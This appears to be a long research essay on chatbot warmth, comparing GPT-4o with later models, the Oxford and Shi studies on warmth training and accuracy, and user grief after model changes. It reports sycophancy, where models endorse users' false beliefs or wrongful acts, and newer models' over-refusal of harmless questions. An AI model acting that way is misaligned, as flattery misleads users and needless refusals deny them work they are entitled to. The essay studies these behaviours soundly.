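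Huang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice. On the 26 scenarios that both models completed, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this quality (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so a developer who looked only at this average could have missed the problem. By a simpler count, GPT-5 gave unsolicited advice in 35% of its turns, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1.

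The size of the drop depends on the judge. With the ordinary support prompt, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave GPT-5 a score of 5.91, while two judges from other companies gave it between 8.1 and 8.5. All three scored GPT-5 higher when it was told to listen. Later models recovered most of the loss. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 points higher than GPT-5, but 0.65 lower than GPT-4.1.

On the same test, however, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Keeman and Keeman used scored just 4.13 for holding back advice, well below GPT-5.

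That low score complicates Keeman and Keeman's claim that newer models are worse at "knowing when to stay quiet". Their advice-safety score penalises harmful advice and advice that only a professional should give. A model can avoid both and still offer someone too many sensible suggestions, so GPT-4o may have given safer advice than the newer models but been worse at listening.

### Putting the comparisons together

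The evidence in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) is too weak to support the users' complaint. The paper gave GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and treated this as objective confirmation of the complaint. But GPT-5's replies in that test had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, so most of them were probably empty or cut off. GPT-4o also scored lower for warmth on the same scale than GPT-3.5 Turbo and the reasoning model o3.

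The stronger comparisons suggest that different qualities moved in different directions:

| Quality | Models compared | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | *chatgpt-4o-latest* and GPT-5.1 and 5.2 chat models | Far fewer |
| Recognising and validating feelings | August 2024 GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini | No detectable difference |
| Holding back unwanted advice | August 2024 GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Better |
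| Answering harmless questions | *chatgpt-4o-latest* and GPT-5.1 and 5.2 chat models | More refusals |
| Creative engagement | *chatgpt-4o-latest* and GPT-5.1 and 5.2 chat models | Much less |
| Engagement over several turns | *chatgpt-4o-latest* and GPT-5.1 and 5.2 chat models | Better |
| Appeal to blind evaluators | *chatgpt-4o-latest* and *gpt-5-chat-latest* | About equal, perhaps slightly lower |

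Only the first row is purely about tone. The rows on refusals and creative work are about willingness to engage, but people may experience unwillingness as coldness. A chatbot can seem guarded when it declines an innocent request, even politely.

The two main studies conflict over how refusals feel. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's steady refusal to give medical advice may have seemed caring, while *When Better Means Less* counts the newer models' extra refusals as a loss. They could both be right if people feel protected when told to ask a doctor before they stop taking a medication, but misjudged when refused an answer to a harmless question.

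Human judgments don't show a large loss of appeal, but they measure something broader than warmth. Surge AI's evaluators flagged more than half of both models' replies for sounding robotic, though GPT-4o did clearly better. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a result more favourable to GPT-5. Seven annotators compared 20 pairs of texts, and they preferred GPT-5's for empathy an estimated 69% of the time when it was set to reason at length. But that study assessed the psychological depth of writing, not how a chatbot treats someone who needs help.

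None of these comparisons measured how warm the replies seemed to people who had relied on GPT-4o. They also left out ChatGPT's memory of its users, which may have been a large part of the rapport. Researchers could take saved replies from GPT-4o and its successors, hide the models' names, and ask former GPT-4o users to rate each reply separately for warmth, flattery and usefulness. This would test whether the wording had become colder, but it would not measure how users experienced returning to the same chatbot every night.

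## Does training a model to be warmer make it less reliable?

If an update has made a chatbot colder, its developer could train it on warmer replies, but this may make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, found that warmer versions of five models made more factual mistakes than the originals. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues disputed that warmth was the cause, arguing that fine-tuning on the same kind of data reduces accuracy similarly whatever the tone.

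### The Oxford experiments

Ibrahim and colleagues began with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT.

1. They sampled 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, spread evenly over several kinds of request, such as factual, creative and technical ones.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.
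3. They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. SocioT warmth scores climbed during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models as they stood after two passes.
4. The original and warm versions answered the same questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers as correct or incorrect.

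The questions came from four tests with clear right answers:

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK disinformation questions | Conspiracy theories and rumours | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The simple average across the four tests is 6.8 points. The study's main figure, 7.43 points, comes from a logistic model that accounts for differences between tests and between models. It is slightly higher partly because the disinformation test counts for less, with 125 questions against 500 for each of the others.

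Some of the mistakes were plainly false statements made in a friendly tone. The preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes two examples. The warm Mistral-Small treated Hitler's escape to Argentina as a real possibility. The warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without US involvement, then added that the US had played a significant role in it.

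The researchers also added sentences about the user's mood, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Only part of that gap reflects sycophancy, because the preprint reports a 7.6-point gap on prompts without a false belief. Adding the false belief widened it by about 3.4 points.

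### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

The study's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, although its main average is 7.43. The higher figures come from particular models under particular conditions. The preprint lists the results for each model, pooled over the four tests:

| Model | Rise on plain questions | Rise when the user was sad | Rise when the user was sad and stated a false belief |
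|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

These are three of the 18 test conditions for each model. Across all 18, the rise reached 10 points in only about a third of cases, nearly all of them with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest rise listed for GPT-4o was 8.1 points. The headline range therefore fairly describes the worst cases but is a poor guide to the typical one.

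The effect of sadness also varied by model, greatly widening the gap in both Llama models and Qwen-32B but narrowing it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A developer can't assume that a warm model will do worst with unhappy users, but the possibility is serious enough to test because these users, like the woman with the funeral bill, need accurate answers.

### Checking for other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model even if nobody changes its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth had made the models less reliable. The warm models largely kept their benchmark scores and refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not simply made them less capable or removed their safeguards.

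Differences in reply length explained little of the increase in errors after warmth training. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on concise, emotionally neutral versions of the replies. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the condition. The preprint indicates that GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual mistakes introduced in the warm replies would have carried over to the cold ones, so those mistakes are unlikely to be what made the warm models less reliable.

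But the cold check did not cover Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions, or Llama-8B. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because the cold training was less stable, and a lower rate would probably do less damage.

Refusals may account for a small part of the result. The researchers left refusals out of the scoring on three of the four tests. The original Llama-70B declined about 4.5% of the MedQA prompts and the warm version only 0.4%, so the warm version's error rate included questions that the original had skipped. Even if the warm version got all of them wrong, these questions would add only about 4 points to its MedQA error rate. The warm versions of Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B declined medical questions slightly more often than the originals, so refusals can't explain their losses there.

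The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it. The effects were weaker and less consistent. On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points of accuracy, while Llama-70B gained 4.4.

### Training without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues trained models on the original ChatGPT replies, which none of these checks did. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and prepared three sets of replies: the originals, warm rewrites, and rewrites whose tone depended on the request. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters, on each set.

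Training on the original replies alone lowered scores substantially. On GSM8K, Llama's score fell from 39% to 25% and DeepSeek's from 82% to 55%. Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to a mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the short tests of facts and reasoning that followed.

Three of their tests measure factual accuracy on the same datasets as the Oxford study. Averaged over the three models, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

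| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The overall average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Both are close to the Oxford figure, but here the loss was no greater with the warm replies than with the original ones.

Training on the original replies also lowered all three models' empathy scores on counselling questions, by 0.22 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently make a model's tone colder even when nobody intends it to.

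Shi and colleagues also found no sign that emotional messages hurt warm models' accuracy more than other models'. In a separate experiment, they added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. Accuracy on a medical reasoning test fell by 4 or 5 points in the two warm models they tried, but by 14 and 6 points in the corresponding models without warmth training.

### Why the two controls disagree

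The Oxford study's cold training and the later study's training on the original replies were both meant to show what fine-tuning does without added warmth. Cold training did little harm, but training on the original replies did a lot. At least three differences between the studies could explain this.

The later study trained its models more intensively than the Oxford team trained its open models, using almost ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, though it made one pass through the data instead of two. Its models were also small, and small models may lose other skills more easily during fine-tuning.

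The replies differed in more than tone. An early ChatGPT wrote the original replies, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the warm versions. Better writing could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The cold replies weren't neutral either, because a direct, concise style may help a model answer factual questions. Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 4 points, a cold style raises it by 4, and a warm style lowers it by another 3. Cold training would look harmless and warm training would appear to lower accuracy by 7 points, although warmth caused only 3 points of that drop.

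The tests also had different formats. Models in the Oxford study answered conversational questions in free text, while Shi and colleagues turned TruthfulQA and MedQA into multiple-choice tests and required exact matches on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Format can change scores a lot. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% on GSM8K in Shi and colleagues' study and 77% in the Oxford study. A model writing a paragraph can go from sympathizing with a user to agreeing with them, which it has little room to do when it must pick option A or B. This would fit the Oxford study's finding that warmth training barely affected the more structured benchmarks.

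A single experiment could resolve most of this. Researchers would have the same model rewrite every reply in a neutral, a cold and a warm style, check the facts in each, and keep the original replies as a fourth set. They would train several models on each set with identical settings, repeat the training to measure chance variation, and test the results in both free text and multiple choice. The effect of warmth would then be

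effect of warmth = errors (warm rewrites) − errors (neutral rewrites)

Comparing a model trained on the neutral rewrites with one trained on the original replies would show the effect of rewriting, and comparing the second model with its version before fine-tuning would show the effect of fine-tuning. Running the whole experiment with 1,600 and with 16,000 conversations would show whether the amount of training changes the results.

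### Honesty and matched tone

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of tasks as their tests. GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone matched to the task. The matched tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might be wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Most of the accuracy losses were now small, even with uniformly warm replies. Mathematics scores fell by at most 4 points. This supports the idea that mismatched data caused much of the earlier losses, but the models had also been trained on questions very similar to the test questions.

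Honesty was an exception. MASK compares what a model appears to believe with what it says under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A score of 1 is best:

| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

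Uniform warmth lowered the score in the three models by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. With only 125 test items, Qwen's drop could be due to chance, but Llama's is too large for that, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all three. Shi and colleagues write that "Warmth is not the root cause" of lost reliability, but their honesty results don't settle whether it is.

The results don't show that warmth was the cause either, because this part of the study had no version with neutral replies. MASK scores also vary widely for other reasons. In the larger experiment, training on the original replies raised Qwen's score by 0.32 and lowered DeepSeek's by 0.26. The warm versions of all three models scored higher than the versions trained on the original replies.

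Comparing uniform warmth with matched tone is more useful, since both versions were trained on the same prompts. Matched tone led by 0.15 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.07 in DeepSeek. Some of that lead may come from the firm examples, which taught the models to correct people, rather than from less warmth.

Matched tone did not eliminate sycophancy. Llama still agreed with the user's stated opinion on more than 90% of survey questions, though its rate of resisting rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. Uniform warmth did at least as well as matched tone on TruthfulQA and MedQA in every model.

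Matched tone has another drawback for a developer trying to restore warmth. In the larger experiment, it raised all three models' honesty scores but lowered their empathy scores on counselling questions, while uniform warmth raised those empathy scores. The smaller training set also assigned tone by the source of the question, so a question like the bereaved woman's would get the direct tone if it came from the arithmetic set, and the reply might omit the condolence. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the tone for each message instead.

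A trial of reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers shape chatbots, also showed a trade-off. A reward centred on empathy raised the counselling score of Qwen2.5-7B from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered its TriviaQA and MASK scores by about 6 points each. The trial was a single run on one model, with no neutral control.

### Evidence from newer models

The five Oxford models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to warmth training. Susceptibility also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models more or less agreeable personas. Agreeableness markedly increased sycophancy in some, including Llama 3.1 8B, but had no effect or the opposite effect in others. Both the Oxford team and Shi's team trained Llama 3.1 8B, so their results for it may overstate the risk for less susceptible models.

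The closest evidence from 2026 models concerns prompts rather than training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated user sent each model five messages, pressing for agreement or sharing worries along the way. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from whether the model accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances and respected their choices.

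The researchers compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of these models failed:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Poor acknowledgement of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
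| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also made all eight worse at acknowledging users, though the decline was statistically significant in only five. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have considered the prompt a clear success.

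The combined prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models, and they acknowledged users at least as well as before. Current models can therefore be warm and still resist pressure. These results probably overstate the prompt's benefit, because Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand to do well on their own scoring rules. The combined prompt also left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did.

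In these conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. The Oxford tests and most of Shi's used single questions, so they could have missed much of any sycophancy that warmth training causes.

### What agreeable replies do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that users would complain if a warmer chatbot became too agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour.

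In one case The Decoder describes, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said no and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

In three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in a 2025 preprint, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet participants rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the harm.

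User ratings could therefore rise after warmth training for the wrong reason, as they probably did in OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show how many of the conflicts stayed unresolved. They also tested sycophancy, which a developer can try to avoid without making the chatbot cold. A reply could offer the woman condolences, give her the $2,600 figure and still ask whether her brother can afford his half.

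## Which shifts in warmth matter for safety, and which are taste?

An update might make a chatbot fill its replies with emojis, or make it congratulate the woman with the funeral bill on cutting off her brother. Users may complain about both as changes of tone, but only the congratulations could cost her a relationship. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. Does the change affect what users believe or do?
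2. Does it affect how the chatbot treats people in distress?
3. Does it make people more dependent on the chatbot?
4. Does the switch itself hurt people, even if the new version is otherwise fine?

If the answer to any of these four questions is yes, the change bears on safety. If all four answers are no, the change is a matter of taste when users disagree about it and a setting can satisfy each of them. A few changes are neither. A harmless new habit that almost everyone dislikes is a fault, and the developer should fix it.

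Shifts in warmth matter for safety to different degrees, since almost any change in tone will affect somebody's trust or mood a little. Overall user preference can't show which shifts are dangerous, because a change can please nearly everyone and still endanger a few. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An A/B test with 10,000 people on each version would include about 15 such users per version. If the new version raised that number to 20, the difference could easily be due to chance.

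The table applies the questions to some typical changes:

| Change in the new version | What is at stake | Would a setting solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's rash plan | What the user does, and who else suffers | No |
| Answers someone in crisis curtly or with a stock phrase | How the chatbot treats people in distress | No |
| Refuses harmless health questions | Whether people find good advice elsewhere | Rarely |
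| Refuses to write a murder scene for a novel | The user's work and patience | Often |
| Uses more emojis, names or swear words, or writes longer replies | Comfort and convenience | Usually |
| Loses a familiar personality overnight | Grief and distress | Only if the old version stays available |

### Flattery, crises and refusals

Praising a user's question is less of a safety concern than endorsing her decision. "What a thoughtful question! The deposit is $2,600" may annoy the bereaved woman, but it gives her the right figure and doesn't change her plans. Telling her that she is right to cut off her brother could change what she does next. Letting her choose a more encouraging setting wouldn't make this harmless, because her brother has no say in her settings. In its post-mortem on the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy was not only unsettling but could also raise concerns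 about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

A developer can make a chatbot praise users less while it still endorses their bad ideas. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, from September 2026, describes users who find recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but asks whether the sycophancy has gone or only become harder to spot. To find out, a tester would have to check whether the chatbot still questions a bad plan, because counting compliments would only measure the praise.

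Tone and substance are harder to separate when the user is in crisis. One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It thanks the user for sharing their feelings, acknowledges the fear, and states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers calming exercises and suggests people to contact. A reply that gave only a crisis number would contain a correct referral but omit the acknowledgment, the correction of the false belief, and the calming exercises.

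Little research seems to have tested whether a cold reply makes someone less likely to seek help. The case for treating it as a safety problem therefore rests mostly on clinical judgement, and clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI asked them whether particular replies were desirable. A chatbot can also get better at recognising a crisis without becoming warmer, as Keeman and Keeman's scores for GPT-5-mini suggest, so crisis recognition and warmth need separate tests.

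The stakes of a needless refusal depend on the request. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler may need an answer within minutes, while a novelist can usually rephrase or use another program. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions, a method that *Helping people when they need it most* describes as teaching the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. Sometimes that means a partial or general answer. The method should reduce flat refusals, but a vague answer could also frustrate the parent. Refusal rates alone can't show whether people who give up on a chatbot find better advice, worse advice or none.

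### What a setting can solve

Since late 2025, OpenAI has handled much of the disagreement over style with settings. In November it added "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" styles to GPT-5.1. On 19 December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set each one to more, less or default. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says users keep the same capabilities and can "adjust the vibe".

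A setting is a good solution for emojis, because people who like them and people who hate them can both have their way. The same is true of swearing, length and the use of names, provided that ChatGPT follows the user's instruction. But a setting helps only those who find it, so the default still matters. A woman whose mother has just died is unlikely to open a menu and set warmth to "More" before asking about a bill.

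It is less clear that warmth should be a setting, since it might affect accuracy or sycophancy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that people often conflate warmth with sycophancy, but that the company can train and test the two separately. The experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues partly support this, since the prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy, though less than the one that put accuracy first.

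In principle, a tester could easily check OpenAI's claim by running the same sycophancy test with warmth set to "Less", "Default" and "More". If the failure rate stays level, warmth can safely be left to users' preference. If it rises with warmth, users who choose a friendlier tone also get worse advice, probably without knowing it. Testing every combination of settings would take more work, because four controls with three positions each give 81 combinations, before adding a base style, custom instructions or memory.

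### When a matter of taste points to something deeper

Some complaints about style are early signs of a safety problem. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about GPT-4o's tone, and the underlying fault was sycophancy. Their unease was a reason to look for specific differences, such as plans the new version had approved that the old one would have questioned, but it didn't prove that the model was unsafe.

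The teasers that OpenAI removed in March 2026, such as "You'll never believe…", are another borderline case. Most people would call them irritating, but they also give the user a reason to send another message, so a tester should check whether they lengthen conversations among people who already rely heavily on the chatbot.

A chatbot's use of names can also matter more than it seems. Most of the people who complained about ChatGPT's use of names in late 2026 probably found it odd or impersonal. But the links in Keverenge's report show that the user who got generic pet names instead of a familiar nickname had posted in a Reddit community called MyBoyfriendIsAI. Someone who regards a chatbot as a partner may take the wrong name as a sign that the partner has gone. The same change in wording was more serious for this user only because of their relationship with the chatbot.

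### When the change itself hurts people

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied this kind of loss in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). The posts covered the 30 days before and after a major update to each product.

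Replika's update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. It also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt romantically rejected. The ChatGPT update was the August 2025 switch to GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance. The researchers classified each post by its sentiment and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health:

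| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users also expressed sadness and anger about loss more often. Users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The references to mental health included words such as "depressed" and "suicide".

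As with the #Keep4o posts, these percentages can't show how many people were upset. Suppose a community had 1,000 posts before the update, 200 of them negative. If 200 more negative posts appeared afterwards and nothing else changed, the negative share would rise from 20% to 33% (400 of 1,200), matching the rise for ChatGPT. Those extra posts could come from 200 disappointed people or from 20 who each wrote ten.

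The stronger reaction to Replika's update fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the two updates also differed in other ways. Replika removed a whole activity without warning, while OpenAI announced a new model that talked differently in ordinary conversations. We can't tell from two cases how much of the difference in reaction came from intimacy, lack of notice or the size of the change.

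The mental-health figures also need care, because the researchers recorded language and made no clinical assessments. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to become attached and to write about a loss. De Freitas suspects that both personal circumstances, such as having fewer offline friends, and the design of the apps contributed. He predicts that average users would still react, but less strongly than Reddit users. Nobody has tested that prediction yet, but it matters because 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters, according to recent polling cited by Boles.

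Even with these limits, the study makes it hard to dismiss abrupt change as a matter of taste. The posts show that at least some users were distressed, and a new emoji setting would not have helped them. Users may also grieve for reasons that comparing old and new replies would not reveal. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities of people with AI companions and found that how people understood an ending depended on how human they thought the companion was, whether the loss seemed final, and who or what they thought had agency in it.

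A developer can influence at least one of these by saying whether the old version might return. This information might soften the loss, but it could also keep people waiting for a version that never returns.

The Replika case also shows that a shift in warmth can matter for safety without necessarily needing to be reversed. The company made the update in response to concerns about children, but it hurt some adults, so the company had to weigh the safety of one group against that of the other. It might have reduced the harm to adults by giving notice or by limiting the change to accounts that could belong to minors, though checking ages reliably is difficult.

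### Should the attachment have existed at all?

Critics of AI companions interpret the grief differently. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, argues that these products have an "inherently deceptive design" and that substituting them for human relationships is dangerous, especially for young people. *Tool or Companion?* argues more broadly that chatbot designs that evoke personality and warmth exploit a human tendency to see minds in things, and lead people to rely emotionally on software. If these critics are right, the harm began when the company encouraged the attachment, and restoring the old persona would prolong it.

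Some research on Replika users is consistent with this view. Aalto University researchers found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in these users' Reddit posts than in posts from comparison groups, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, participants often said they had turned to a companion while lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. The distress may therefore have come first, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

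De Freitas takes a more favourable view of attachment. He told Boles that it can make people more resilient by giving them a sense of security and support. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), he distinguished attachment from dysfunctional dependence, in which people keep using an app even after it has harmed their mental health. But he agrees with the critics that attachment exposes people to harm from a company's decisions.

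The disagreement is partly about benefits. If companions reliably made people less lonely, the risk of a painful update might be worth taking. The randomised trials give little evidence that they do. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made no detectable difference to emotional health. The trials don't show large average harm either, but a few people could benefit or suffer a great deal without changing the average much.

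Even if an attachment was a mistake, that doesn't justify ending it suddenly. A doctor who believes that a patient should never have started taking a sedative will still usually reduce the dose gradually. A developer could similarly make its next version less likely to encourage attachment in new users, while giving existing users notice and time with the old one. However, some people would become more attached during the extra months.

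*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies a related asymmetry. The relationships have no natural endpoint, so a user may have no obvious occasion to leave, but the company can end them quickly by withdrawing the product. The paper offers hypotheses about the resulting harm and no measurements, but both traits are easy to recognise in the GPT-4o protests.

### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

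In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI considers it acceptable to enjoy a chatbot's company, but treats exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations as a warning sign. A detailed guide describes good and bad replies to people who show signs of such attachment.

In one sample conversation, a user says that they prefer talking to AI. The reply thanks them, says that the chatbot is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. A developer can therefore discourage reliance on a chatbot without making it cold. A blunt "You should talk to real people" might score well on a test that checked only whether the reply encouraged human contact, so the test would need a separate score for warmth to distinguish the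 two replies.

OpenAI measured the effect of its October update in three ways:

| Measure | Comparison | Reduction in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | About 95% |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | About 80% |
| Experts' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The 95% figure follows from the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, so undesired replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the scores don't describe ordinary use.

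The experts' figure is much lower, but it uses a different baseline, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated scores are inflated. There is still reason to give the experts more weight, because OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. High automated scores therefore show that the model learned the guides, much as the thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 showed that it had learned to earn approval. The clinicians are a more independent check, although some of those who supported the work also wrote ideal replies for OpenAI.

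None of the three measures shows whether users became less dependent. A person might read a kind reminder about their friends every evening and keep talking to the chatbot until midnight. To find out, OpenAI would have to follow users over time and ask about their relationships and obligations.

Both versions in the addendum were GPT-5, and their labels are dated only seven weeks apart. Someone who complained in October that GPT-5 had become more distant might therefore have been reacting to a deliberate safety improvement, an accidental loss of warmth, or both.

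### What developers say about tone

OpenAI has changed its written policy on style considerably. The February 2025 edition of its Model Spec described a default manner that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation.

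The new edition drops most of the detailed style guidance so that a model can adapt its style to each person's preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition keeps some firmer defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one they haven't asked for just to please them. The bereaved woman could therefore ask for the strongest case for cutting off her brother, but her anger alone should not make the chatbot take her side.

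Honesty and harm are matters of principle, while layout and manner are mostly up to the user, which resembles the distinction between safety and taste. Condolences are harder to classify. OpenAI's idea of care includes attention to people's circumstances and respect for social norms, so leaving out "I'm so sorry about your mother" might break that principle even if no style rule requires the phrase.

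The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI wrongly treated some values as matters of style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, he objects that the company removed or played down "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of retiring style guidance. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes. His objection matters most for values that no specific rule enforces, because a model could avoid every listed harm and answer honestly but still treat people without kindness.

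We can't tell from the revised Spec alone whether ChatGPT has become colder, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). But the revision makes tone regressions harder to define. A tester could previously compare a reply with the warm, empathetic default OpenAI had described. Now two users may properly get different styles, so the tester has to know what each user prefers.

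Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which stresses character and virtue. Anthropic writes in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that every Claude model has "a unique character" and that some users prefer older models even when newer ones are more capable. It lists the loss to these users among the drawbacks of retiring a model, alongside safety risks, missed research opportunities and possible harm to the models themselves.

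Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 before its retirement produced a request for support for users moving between models, and Anthropic then published a trial support page. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments.

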